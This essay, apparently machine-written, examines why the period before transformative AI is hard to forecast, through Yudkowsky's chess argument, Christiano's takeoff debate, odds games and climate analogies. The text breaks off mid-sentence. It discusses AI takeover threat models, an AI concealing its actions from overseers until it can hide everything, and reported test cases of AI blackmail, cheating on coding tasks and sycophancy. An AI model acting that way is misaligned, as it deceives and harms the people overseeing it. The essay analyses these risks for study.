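# Forecasting the period just before transformative AI: why it is hard and what warning signs might be visible

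## What is being forecast, and where the question comes from

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Researchers, investors and governments try to forecast it. Oddly, some forecasters are confident about the end state, in which, say, AI outperforms people at everything or people have lost control of events, but will not say what the world looks like a year earlier.

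Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was warning about superhuman AI years before any of today's AI companies existed, take this position openly. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence, an AI more capable than any human at almost every mental task, would kill everyone if a company built it with anything like present methods. But they also write that "pathways are harder to predict than endpoints" and, in passages reproduced in *Book Review*, a long online review, that they do not know how the headlines about AI will read in two years.

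We can often predict how something will end without knowing what will happen before then, so a theory that forecasts the ending but rules out nothing about the year before is not necessarily evasive. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* cites the book's example of a lottery ticket, whose buyer will almost certainly lose even though nobody can say which numbers the buyer will choose or which will come up. Similarly, a beginner who plays a chess champion will almost certainly lose, though nobody can predict the moves. But many processes do show signs of their outcome along the way, so the claim that AI is like these cases needs an argument.

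### Three questions

Part of the confusion comes from treating three questions as one: what eventually happens, when it happens, and what an observer could see shortly before. Yudkowsky and Soares use the physicist Leo Szilard to separate the first two in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Szilard wrote a letter in 1939 warning the United States about nuclear weapons. He was right that they were possible and would matter enormously, but he had no way to know that the first one would be ready to test in six years.

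The same case shows that the answer to the third question, unlike the answers to the other two, depends on who is observing. In the summer of 1944, a year before that test, a newspaper reader could see a world war but nothing about atomic bombs, because the work was secret, while a physicist on the project could see a great deal.

Answering one of the three questions helps surprisingly little with the others. A forecaster could get the date right and still be quite wrong about what the preceding year would feel like, or have no view on dates and still draw up a good list of signs. Yudkowsky and Soares claim to know the outcome but say they don't know the date. They are also pessimistic about the signs, and see a strong chance that nobody will know the timing until it is too late for governments to act together.

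### The terms

The comparison with the industrial revolution sets a very high bar. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that used the term "transformative AI" in 2016 to mark out which work it wanted to fund, found that most readers took it to mean the sort of change that business writers call a fourth industrial revolution. To correct this, it published charts of six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, which show a much larger change after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. A footnote to the charts adds that developments up to 1810 may have all but guaranteed the eventual effect of industrialisation, when most of it was still to come. This matters to anyone watching for transformative AI, because the decisive developments can happen long before their effects appear in the statistics.

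A decisive capability jump is a narrower idea than transformative AI. It is a rise in AI ability, over months or less, after which people or rival systems can no longer catch up or reverse it. The run-up is the period just before such a jump, lasting months or at most a few years. Transformative AI need not involve a jump. Steam power took generations to spread, and AI might also transform the world slowly enough for everyone to respond.

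The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the term "takeoff" standard, used it for the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. According to *Superintelligence 6*, part of a reading guide to the book, he called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. Tom Davidson, in a report for Open Philanthropy, instead measures takeoff from when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily do 100%. Much of Davidson's takeoff therefore happens before AI reaches human level in Bostrom's sense. Two people can agree on every event and still disagree about whether takeoff was slow, so it helps to check which definition a forecaster is using.

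An intelligence explosion is one mechanism that could make takeoff short. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define it as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce by doing AI research, and that workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software (algorithms, data, code) because a company can use an improved program for research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

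An explosion could produce a decisive jump in capability, but it might not. The resulting AI systems might be superhuman in only a few fields, such as mathematics, for a long time, or the new abilities might spread among rivals so quickly that none of them gets too far ahead for the others to catch up.

### Two senses of "taking over"

People who say that AI will take over may mean that it will do most of the work or that it will end human control. MacAskill (2025) separates the two in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. He argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of technological progress into years or months. His long list of the dangers such a period would bring includes AI takeover, in which AI systems with the wrong aims overpower humanity, and takeover by whichever people control the AI.

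AI will be transformative in the first sense only if it can do the tasks more cheaply than people, there is enough hardware to run all the copies, and employers and regulators allow its use. These conditions do not involve the AI systems' aims, which are half of the argument for the second sense. That argument requires showing that AI systems would pursue ends people do not share, that they could get past whatever people do to stop them, and that nobody would notice in time.

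Either could happen without the other. People might hand over nearly all their work but keep the power to switch the machines off. Yudkowsky's central expectation is that the economy grows at an ordinary rate until AI kills everyone quite suddenly, with no long period beforehand in which machines do people's jobs. The two are still causally linked, because, as Chan and colleagues point out, people who drop out of AI research lose both the opportunities and the expertise to spot faults in the systems that replace them. But they call for different evidence. A fall in the employment of programmers is evidence about the first sense and almost no evidence about the second. An AI system that hides its actions from its overseers is evidence about the second, even if it has never put anyone out of work.

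### How the idea developed

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good guessed that the first one would probably use vast artificial neural circuitry, a guess that has held up well. He declined to speculate about its successors, since machines would be designing them: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He thought the first ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to arrive within the twentieth century.

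*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) turned this into a claim about the limits of extrapolation. Vinge, a science-fiction writer, had noticed that colleagues who tried to write carefully about the future kept running into "an opaque wall" that was getting closer. He called the event behind it the Singularity, the point at which existing models stop working, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

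Vinge was mostly uncertain about what would follow the Singularity, and he was fairly specific about the period before it. He expected "symptoms" such as automation moving into higher and higher-level jobs and radical ideas becoming commonplace ever faster. He also said that if the Singularity were not coming, hardware performance would level off early in the twenty-first century because nobody could automate the design work. Yudkowsky and Soares take nearly the opposite position, as they are confident about the outcome but uncertain about the path to it. The two accounts agree only about the trigger. Vinge thought it would probably surprise even the researchers who set it off, who would believe they were just adjusting some parameters.

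In 2008 the argument moved to speed. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson held a long online debate about whether an AI could quickly improve its own abilities, which Hanson doubted. The period before human-level AI became a subject in its own right in 2017, when Yudkowsky published an essay arguing that no event in that period would work as a fire alarm, a signal that makes it socially acceptable to act.

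The period just before transformative AI was also the main subject of the exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), which began as Yudkowsky's running commentary on an earlier essay by Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. Christiano had written that the main disagreement was about what happens before superintelligence, not after it. He offered a testable prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the dispute, puts the present doubling time at about 25 years. This implies growth of just under 3% a year, whereas doubling in four years requires about 19%, so the run-up would be obvious if Christiano is right.

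Christiano argues that an incredibly capable AI will have a slightly worse predecessor, which will already be transforming the world. Yudkowsky accepts that there will be such a predecessor but denies that it will transform the world. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery, yet they have far less than 10% of the human effect on the planet. He also argues that an AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing has reason to wait until it can hide everything. Paperwork slows much of the economy too, so a better AI may not raise output. Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI companies work on usefulness directly, which should make it improve more smoothly. Yudkowsky took the same case to show that a small change in design can produce a large gain in generality at once. Human evolution happened only once, so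 it is hard to see how it could settle the disagreement.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* brought the argument to general readers in 2025, including its distinction between easy and hard calls about the future. Whether it is an easy call that everyone dies is still disputed. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) argues that it is not, and even *Book Review*, which is largely sympathetic, would say only that everyone probably dies.

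### Late 2026

For most of this history the run-up was hypothetical, but it is less so now that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, up from a few seconds in 2023. The same systems sometimes cheat or misdescribe their work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve. Productivity gains are not yet large enough to set off an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. By some extrapolations, which Chan and colleagues call tentative, AI will be doing months-long research projects by the middle of 2028. The group, which includes people at OpenAI and Anthropic as well as the academic pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wants governments to prepare in advance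 and act on those preparations as evidence comes in, which requires someone to decide which evidence counts.

### Researchers who expect no jump

The transformation being forecast may never happen. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra imagines that AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of science in 2028 and asks how fast physical technology would improve afterwards. On the fast view, AI speeds up AI research in a feedback loop for some months while batteries, materials and spacecraft improve hardly more than usual, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive within months or even days. On the slow view, the same feedback loop cannot start until machines also do the physical work of making chips and everything else AI depends on, which takes years and would be visible to outsiders. Cotra suspects that most people who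 doubt the extreme risks hold neither view and instead expect automated science to speed research up modestly, or merely to keep it from slowing down.

Their reason is that research gets harder as it goes on. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping progress at the same rate has taken more and more researchers, because the easier discoveries came first. A large number of automated researchers might spend their effort offsetting this growing difficulty, and some of it duplicating one another's work. They would also have to share limited computing power for experiments. Some tasks may resist automation and hold up the rest, and a large training run can take three months or more however capable the researchers are. Outside software, progress also has to wait for laboratory experiments, supply chains and regulators.

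Chan and colleagues, who set out most of these obstacles themselves, think the evidence leans towards AI overcoming them, but they acknowledge that the evidence is thin. They have mixed findings on computing power and no direct evidence on slow processes such as training runs. The doubters could therefore still be right. If they are, there will be no run-up to recognise, because AI will do a growing share of the work while the world changes at about its usual speed.

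## The chess argument: predicting who wins without predicting the moves

The comparison with a beginner playing a chess champion rests on a longer argument that Yudkowsky set out in 2008. He argued that the weaker player cannot predict the champion's moves but can predict that the champion will win.

### Unpredictable moves, predictable result

Suppose you are playing Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict every move it would make, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. You can't play that well, so you can't predict all its moves. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, generalises this to any domain too complicated for perfect play, where a less intelligent agent cannot predict exactly what a more intelligent one will do. Deep Blue's own programmers gave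 up the ability to predict its next move when they built a program that played better than they did.

A reader of the entry objected that anyone could work through Deep Blue's calculations with pencil and paper and get every move right. This is true in theory, but it would take far too long, so the principle is about what people can predict unaided in the time they have. It also fails in very simple games. Once you have worked out noughts and crosses, no opponent can play it better than you, however intelligent. Parts of the real world may be a little like that. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that physics constrains energy production so tightly that people would already have at least considered whatever a superintelligence built.

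The other half of the argument is that you can still predict the result. Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win, and they had good reason to think it would succeed. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, named after Vinge, describes this state of mind, in which we become less confident about a smarter agent's exact actions and more confident about their outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with a newer program, Stockfish 17, in If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* puts the best programs above 3,600 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, while the highest rating any human has reached is 2,882. If the two figures were strictly comparable, the Elo formula would give that human an expected score of less than 2% against one of these programs.

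You can sometimes predict how a process will end without knowing its steps. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't say which way the car will turn at any junction, and you don't even need to know where the journey starts. Knowing that your friend wants you to catch the flight and can find the way is enough to predict that you will arrive.

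### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital uses an imaginary second player to show how odd this knowledge is. At each of Deep Blue's turns, you write down a probability for every legal move. If there are 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, you can give each of them 5%. Those numbers are well calibrated, meaning that the moves you rate at 5% happen 5% of the time. Most people can do slightly better. Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) gives the original version, with Kasparov in place of Deep Blue. Yudkowsky says he plays about two games a year, but he could guess that Kasparov is more likely to open with the king's pawn than with the king's knight's pawn, and that Kasparov won't leave himself open to checkmate on the next move.

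RandomBlue is a program that chooses each move at random, using the probabilities you assign to Deep Blue's possible moves. Before every move, you therefore have the same expectations about what RandomBlue and Deep Blue will play. Yet Deep Blue will easily beat you, and you will easily beat RandomBlue. RandomBlue plays worse than you do because it has only your chess knowledge and often doesn't choose the move you think is best.

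Two players can get identical forecasts for every move but opposite forecasts for the game, as a simplified case shows. Suppose ten positions decide the game. In each, you can narrow Deep Blue's choice to two moves, one that keeps a winning advantage and one that throws it away. You can't tell which is which, so you give each 50%. RandomBlue in effect tosses a coin every time, so its chance of getting all ten right is 1 in 2^10, or about one in a thousand. Deep Blue gets all ten right if it can see far enough ahead. You give each of its moves 50% because you don't know which one is good, but you are fairly sure that Deep Blue will play the good one.

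You have this uncertainty about chess only because you can't compute all the consequences of what you already know. The rules you know determine which of the two moves wins. A logically omniscient reasoner, meaning one who could work out every consequence of what they know, would see which move was right and would stop giving them 50% each. We can't do that, so our beliefs about who will win contain information that our probabilities for individual moves leave out.

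For the same reason, an unexpected move can be good or bad news, depending on which opponent plays it. Let EU[x] be Deep Blue's estimate of its chance of winning if it plays x. Deep Blue plays x only when EU[x] is greater than EU[y] for every other legal move y. If it plays z, a move you thought very unlikely, then it rated z above every alternative, including the ones you thought were excellent. Some of those may be worse than you believed, but most likely z is much better than you believed. It might be a queen sacrifice whose point you have missed, so you should now expect to do worse. If RandomBlue plays z, it has probably just picked a bad move at random, and you should expect to win sooner.

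One commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* objected that a pinball also takes an unpredictable route to a predictable end. Another replied that you could calculate that the ball will reach the hole from the chances of every bounce, without supposing that it has any aim. Knowing the chances of Kasparov's every move would not be enough to work out that he wins, because those chances describe RandomBlue equally well. You also need to know that he is trying to win. The chess argument therefore applies only to agents with goals, and claims about radioactive decay, climate or chemical reactions need separate support.

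### What the argument assumes

In chess, everyone knows what the stronger player is aiming for, the gap in skill can be very large, the game has a winner, and the weaker player can't change the rules or take the board away. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who puts the chance that AI causes human extinction this century below 20%, doubts that AI resembles chess in these ways. In a discussion of the communications strategy that MIRI published in 2024, he asked why we should assume a zero-sum game, in which one side can gain only what the other loses, and why we should assume just two players, with all humans on one side and all AIs on the other. He also asked whether the AI wants to win at all, and whether winning means that it ends up with more resources than people or that it kills everyone.

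The most basic question is what an AI wants, because the prediction about Deep Blue depends on knowing its goal, which its programmers gave it. Nobody can look up the goals of an AI that acquired its behaviour in training, and it might not have goals in the relevant sense. Goals are also harder to predict than beliefs. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, points out that programs that get good at predicting the same thing end up with similar outputs. For example, almost any competent predictor of a webcam's view of the sky will expect blue, grey or black. Competent agents have no comparable reason to want the same things.

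Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a smarter AI is more likely to achieve whatever goal it is pursuing, but they do not claim to know what a superintelligence would want. To forecast what would happen to people, they also need the premise that agents with very different goals have uses for the same things. Arbital illustrates this premise with an alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables. An engineer could infer that the machine was built to move energy efficiently without knowing what the energy was for. If most ambitious goals require energy and materials, an AI would compete with people for them whatever it ultimately wanted.

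This also partly answers the zero-sum objection. But two parties can want the same resources without being enemies. Companies and countries compete for resources all the time and mostly trade, because they would lose more by fighting. An AI strong enough to take everything easily would have less reason to trade, so this reply depends on a very large gap in power. It also depends on the AI not caring about people, and the chess analogy provides no evidence about that.

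Barnett's objection about the two sides is stronger the longer AI develops gradually. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, point out that people in a real conflict, unlike chess players, can use every tool they have, including other AI systems. They think the relevant contest is between AI systems with long-term plans of their own and people helped by AI systems that have only short-term goals, such as writing a piece of software. They also expect long-range strategy to help less in the real world than in chess, because so many people's actions interact that even a very able planner can't see far ahead.

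I find the first point stronger than the second.

Their doubts about planning date from the time of GPT-3, and AI systems have since moved from writing short pieces of text to working on research tasks that take experts hours or days. The point about tools holds up better today, but only if the AI systems on the human side do what people want. If those systems share the other side's goals, or hide their own, people can rely on fewer of them than they think.

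Even people who accept most of MIRI's argument disagree about what counts as winning. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who describes his views as similar to MIRI's but less extreme, said in the same discussion that literal extinction was less than 50% likely, but that something comparably bad was more than 50% likely. The rules of chess specify which final positions count as a win, so "Kasparov wins" is a definite prediction, but "the AI wins" could mean anything from people owning a smaller share of a much larger economy to everyone being dead. The chess argument gives no basis for predicting which of these outcomes would occur.

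The stronger side doesn't have to be better at everything. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes positions that Stockfish misjudges but a beginner can judge correctly, and Stockfish still beats every human. An AI could likewise be dangerous despite silly weaknesses, unless its opponents could steer events towards them. But our confidence in Stockfish also comes from a huge number of past games, and we have no such record of superhuman AI against humanity.

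### Games at queen's odds

A stronger chess player can make a game more even by giving odds, which means starting without one or more pieces. At queen's odds, the stronger side starts without its queen, the most powerful piece, and a fairly weak amateur can beat ordinary Stockfish most of the time. A large enough material advantage therefore outweighs even a vast difference in skill, so anyone forecasting the winner has to know what each side starts with.

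The head start a person needs to beat a chess engine depends on how the engine was trained and how fast the game is. Ordinary engines choose moves as if their opponents will reply perfectly, so they are bad at setting traps when they are far behind. Volunteers have adapted the engine Leela Chess Zero to do better. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman and a fellow developer, describes how they train it on hundreds of thousands of games in which it starts with fewer pieces against a program that imitates human play. It learns to look for moves that people are likely to answer wrongly. When it starts without its queen, Kaufman generally loses to it at blitz, where each player has only a few minutes for the whole game, but generally wins at slower speeds.

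The size of the handicap matters a lot. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, drew a match of very quick games against Leela when it started without its queen. At blitz, he lost by 9.5 to 4.5 when Leela started without a rook and by 14 to 2 when it started without a knight, according to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Kaufman describes a contest in which Leela started each game without its queen and its opponent without a knight. He offered $300 to the first strong titled player to outscore Leela over 30 consecutive games. With three minutes a side, Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so he allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed, and only Jeffery Xiong, an elite blitz player, finished ahead, by 20 to 14. Kaufman is sure that Leela's results would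 get noticeably worse with each added minute.

With a bigger handicap, even a novice can win. A reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played perhaps fifteen normal games of chess, beat Leela after about nine attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. The reader exchanged pieces until Leela had so few possible moves that the reader could check each one for danger. This strategy relies on the exception to Vinge's principle, because in a simpler game there is less that only the better player can see.

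People would begin a conflict with AI with something like an extra queen, because they control the power stations, the factories and the computers that the AI runs on. The odds games suggest that such an advantage could be decisive, especially if people had time to think. But they also suggest that it is hard to know how large an advantage is enough. Someone who had tested queen's odds only against Stockfish would have badly overestimated how safe an extra queen makes a human player against Leela, even though both engines play by the same rules. A chess engine also cannot add pieces from outside the game, whereas an AI might earn money, copy itself to other computers or persuade people to help it.

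### How far the argument reaches

The chess argument takes Deep Blue's existence as given, so it supports only a conditional forecast: if an AI is far more capable than everyone else, has aims that conflict with theirs and has the means to act, it will probably get its way, even if nobody can say how. The argument can't be used to predict whether or when anyone will build such an AI.

The run-up to transformative AI depends mostly on researchers, executives, investors and officials, and on AI systems that are still weaker than the institutions using them. Vinge's principle doesn't apply to any of these, because they are not smarter than the forecaster. They may still be hard to predict, since companies keep secrets and react to one another, but those are ordinary forecasting difficulties. These difficulties also make the end state harder to predict. You can count on reaching the airport because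 one competent driver is heading there, but the run-up involves many people and organizations with different goals.

The principle does apply to parts of the run-up in which AI systems already surpass people. If they do much of the work of AI research, nobody will be able to say in advance which improvements they will find. But the argument also implies that we should expect to be better at predicting the results of that research than its methods. The argument separates actions from their consequences, not the near future from the distant future. You can predict that Stockfish will probably have the better position by its thirtieth move, even though you can't predict the move itself.

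This is why Barnett's complaint about the missing predictions is serious. He regards the claim that endpoints are easier to predict than intermediate points as "a cop-out", because the reverse is usually true, and he thinks a theory that supports such confidence about the end should also yield new predictions about the time before it. Another participant proposed a more modest standard, which seems right. A theory of where AI leads need not predict the headlines, but it should predict something that other theories don't. Similarly, an astronomer who knows that an asteroid will hit the Earth may not know its colour, but can say where it will appear in the sky beforehand.

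Kokotajlo replied that MIRI's theory and its more optimistic rivals make the same predictions until it is basically too late, which is unfortunate for us but doesn't count against the theory. That is logically possible, but if the theories agree about everything we can observe beforehand, those observations can't be a reason to prefer MIRI's theory either. Its supporters would have to base their confidence on the theoretical arguments alone.

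The RandomBlue example also applies to watching AI systems in the period before transformative AI. When a system does something its developers thought very unlikely, it may have blundered or found something they missed. They can't tell which from how surprised they are, because the same improbable move is a good sign from one player and a bad sign from the other. They have to find out what the system was trying to do and how good it is at doing it.

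## When an end state is easier to predict than the states before it

Barnett complained that MIRI predicts the end of the story but not the middle. In the online discussion of the institute's communications strategy, published on 29 May 2024, one participant replied that this pattern was "pretty standard". People can forecast the climate of 2100 but not the weather two months from now. Chemists know what a reaction will produce but can hardly observe its intermediate stages. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will almost certainly decay within an hour, but nobody can predict when.

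Nothing in these examples is trying to win, so the reason Stockfish's victory is predictable doesn't apply to them. Their end states are predictable for several other reasons, each of which holds only under certain conditions that AI may or may not meet.

### Many paths to one place

The final mixture of a chemical reaction is easier to predict than the intermediate stages because it depends on fewer things. At a fixed temperature and pressure, the mixture settles where a quantity called free energy is lowest. That point depends only on the ingredients and the conditions, so chemists can calculate it without following the reaction. Adding the ingredients in a different order affects the intermediate stages but not the final mixture.

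However, a reaction can be too slow to reach its predicted end state in practice. Graphite is more stable than diamond at room temperature and ordinary pressure, so diamond should turn into graphite, but it does so far too slowly for anyone to notice. Chemists can't work out how long the change will take from the difference in stability alone.

Predicting an end state without knowing the path to it also requires that only one resting place be within reach. A marble released anywhere in a round bowl ends up at the bottom, but if the bowl has two hollows, you need to know something about the marble's path to say which one it will end up in. Some scientists think global warming could shut down the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries warm water north. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026)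 reports on a workshop of 61 experts who considered it plausible that the AMOC has more than one stable state, like the bowl with two hollows. The speed of warming could also determine whether the circulation survives, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor* (2026). If so, two futures that reach the same temperature at different speeds could end with different ocean circulation.

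### Certain eventually, uncertain at a given time

For an atom with half-life h, the probability that it has decayed by time t is

1 − 2^(−t/h).

If an atom has a half-life of one minute, the chance that it has decayed is about 1% after one second, 50% after one minute and 99.9% after ten minutes. After an hour, the chance that it is still there is about one in a billion billion. The forecast is hardest around the median time, here one minute, by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. It is easy for the near future, well before the median, and for times well after it.

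The same participant applied this to the Atlantic circulation, using a projection that it would collapse between now and 2095, with a median of 2050. It would then be more than 95% likely to have collapsed by 2100 but about 60% likely to be still running in 2040, which makes 2040 "literally less predictable". *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) also estimates a collapse around the middle of the century, but with a 95% confidence interval from 2037 to 2109. On those figures, 2040 is easy to predict because the circulation will almost certainly still be running, and the years that are hard to predict come later.

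Both calculations assume that the event will happen sooner or later. Let q be the probability that it ever happens. The probability that it has happened by time t is then

q × (1 − 2^(−t/h)),

which climbs towards q instead of towards 1. If q is 90%, the forecast passes through 50% on its way up and ends fairly confident. If q is 50%, the forecast is 25% after one half-life and creeps up towards 50%, so the distant future is the hardest part to predict. The pattern appears only if q is above one half.

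Experts disagree about q for the Atlantic circulation. MacGilchrist and colleagues found broad agreement that the circulation will weaken, but not that it can tip into a collapse under realistic warming. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* reports that none of the latest generation of climate models shows an abrupt collapse this century, although the United Nations' climate panel has less confidence in that finding than it once had.

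People dispute q for AI too. Barnett understood several people at MIRI to put the chance of human extinction this century above 80% unless the world pauses AI development, while his own figure was below 20%. At the higher figure, the end state is easier to predict than the states before it, whereas at Barnett's, forecasts about extinction get less certain the further ahead they extend. The mechanism can't settle which figure is right, because q is one of its inputs.

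### How much detail the forecast contains

Suppose a forecaster predicts five things about the year before a decisive jump: which company leads, whether unemployment has risen, whether the United States and China have a treaty on AI, whether most voters are worried, and whether the best systems are open to the public. If each prediction has a 60% chance of being right and they are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.6^5, or about 8%. The chance is higher if the predicted details tend to occur together, but it can never exceed the chance of the least likely one.

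"AI outperforms people at everything" is a single claim that comes true regardless of which company gets there or what voters think. Each alternative route to that outcome makes it more likely. If there were five independent routes, each with a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is about 83%.

This explains why nobody can write next year's headlines, but it doesn't depend on how far ahead the forecast is. One reply in the 2024 discussion was that weather and climate forecasts differ in detail as well as distance, since a weather forecast is about one day and a climate forecast is about an average over many years. If the level of detail is kept the same, the weather in three days is easier to predict than the weather in ten, and the climate of 2040 is usually easier to predict than the climate of 2100. The Atlantic example is a better answer to Barnett because the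 yes-or-no question is the same for both dates.

A forecaster can also make vague predictions about the run-up. "AI systems do most of the research at the leading AI companies" is no more detailed than "AI outperforms people at everything", so the arithmetic is no reason to avoid such predictions.

A simple forecast of an end state can still depend on several premises, which makes high confidence harder to justify. Barnett summarized MIRI's argument that everyone dies as three premises, in wording he expected MIRI to dislike: someone builds a powerful AI with long-term goals of its own, it quickly becomes strong enough to take over at almost no risk to itself, and its goals have almost nothing to do with human welfare. If each premise is 80% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all three hold is only 51%. For that probability to reach 80%, the premises would need to average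 about 93%. Someone might reasonably be that confident in each one.

### A year before what?

The date of "one year before the jump" depends on when the jump comes. Suppose a forecaster thinks the jump is equally likely to come in 2028 or 2045, and wants to estimate the probability that most programmers will have lost their jobs a year earlier. The forecaster might say 10% if that year is 2027 and 90% if it is 2044. The average is 50%, the same answer that someone who knew nothing about the question might give, even though the forecaster has a fairly firm opinion about each case.

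Forecasters don't need to know when an end state will arrive to predict it, as long as it looks much the same whenever it arrives. The same is true of features of the run-up that depend on how close the event is, rather than on the calendar date. The day before an asteroid hits the Earth, it is very close to the Earth, whatever the year. Similarly, shortly before a jump in AI capability, somebody must have the computers and research methods that will produce it. Forecasters who don't know the date have the best chance of getting features like these right.

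Forecasters who don't know when transformative AI will arrive can also give a separate forecast for each possible date. For example, they could predict that if it arrives by 2028, most programmers will still have jobs the year before. That prediction is useful, and later events could show it to be wrong.

### Judging only settled positions

A chess program usually can't search to the end of the game, so it has to stop somewhere and score the position, for instance by adding up the pieces. If it stops halfway through an exchange, the score can be absurd. For example, when White's queen takes a defended pawn, White is a pawn ahead, but Black can take the queen on the next move. Programmers avoid this with quiescence search, in which the program continues past its usual stopping point, through captures and other forcing moves, until nothing is about to be taken, and then scores the position.

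Some people apply the same idea to AI. In Nick Shapiro's game *The choice before us*, the player runs an AI company and wins by achieving five wonders, such as a cure for cancer, without letting an uncontrolled AI loose. The company is normally very close to superintelligence by then, but the game ends without showing what happens next. Anyone who judges the future by how good life is shortly before a jump makes the same mistake as the program that counts the pawn.

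This is sensible advice about which states to evaluate, but it doesn't make them easier to forecast. Different exchanges lead to different quiet positions, and the program still has to work out which one it will reach. Captures in chess must also run out eventually, because there are only 30 pieces to take besides the kings, but there is no guarantee that history will settle. One critic of the analogy doubted that anything short of a single dominant superintelligence could make the world stable, and thought that getting through the next few years might be hard enough to deserve attention in its own right. If the critic is right, judging only settled states leaves out the futures in which people get by without the world becoming stable.

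### Forecasts of points on the way

People who make good long-range forecasts can usually say something about the period in between as well. One participant in the 2024 discussion pointed out that scientists who forecast the climate of 2100 almost always forecast 2040 and 2070 too, and that it would be suspicious if they didn't. The same goes for the astronomer and the asteroid.

Forecasts of an epidemic's middle and end can be tightly linked. Suppose someone forecasts that infections will grow at a steady rate from 1,000 to 10 million in five months. That forecast implies about 40,000 infections after two months, so if there are still only 1,000 by then, it is probably wrong. The same person could reasonably have no idea how long a vaccine will take.

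The states before a sudden collapse can also be predictable. In an ocean simulation from *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026), the Gulf Stream shifts 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the Atlantic circulation collapses. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen base their dates for the collapse on another prediction of the theory, that fluctuations become larger and slower as the circulation nears its threshold. The experts at the 2026 workshop broadly agreed that such statistical signals are not yet reliable enough to use, partly because of false alarms. A theory can therefore predict signs that have little practical use, but researchers can still check them against data.

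One defender of MIRI's position offered flight as a counterexample. Leonardo da Vinci guessed from watching birds that people would fly, long before anyone had a working machine. His design was wrong, and he couldn't have predicted anything useful about 1902, the year before the Wright brothers' first powered flight. Barnett replied that he accepted such arguments for the claim that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous, but not for the claim that doom is more than 80% likely this century. That seems right, because Leonardo's reasoning established only that flight was possible, not when it would happen or how aircraft would affect the world.

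Another participant thought that a correct theory might predict signs that appear only after the point of no return. They did predict one intermediate step, that a fairly safe AI able to do many office jobs, such as "GPT6", would probably come before a deadly one. But people who expect no disaster would also predict the safer AI, so seeing it would be weak evidence for either view.

### Whether anyone can test the theory

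Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu argue at length in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that nobody can test Yudkowsky and Soares's theory if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence and none about earlier systems. They are hardly neutral, since they founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, and their critics say the company's efforts will destroy the world.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases of AI systems blackmailing people in tests, cheating on coding tasks and flattering users excessively, and say this is what one would expect if training gives AI systems alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that these vices are very human, so they fit better with the view that AI systems have picked up human motives. They also object that Yudkowsky and Soares discount friendly behaviour on the grounds that companies train chatbots to sound friendly whatever their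 underlying motives. They compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

The objection about friendly behaviour is the better of the two, and probability theory shows why. For any theory H and possible observation E,

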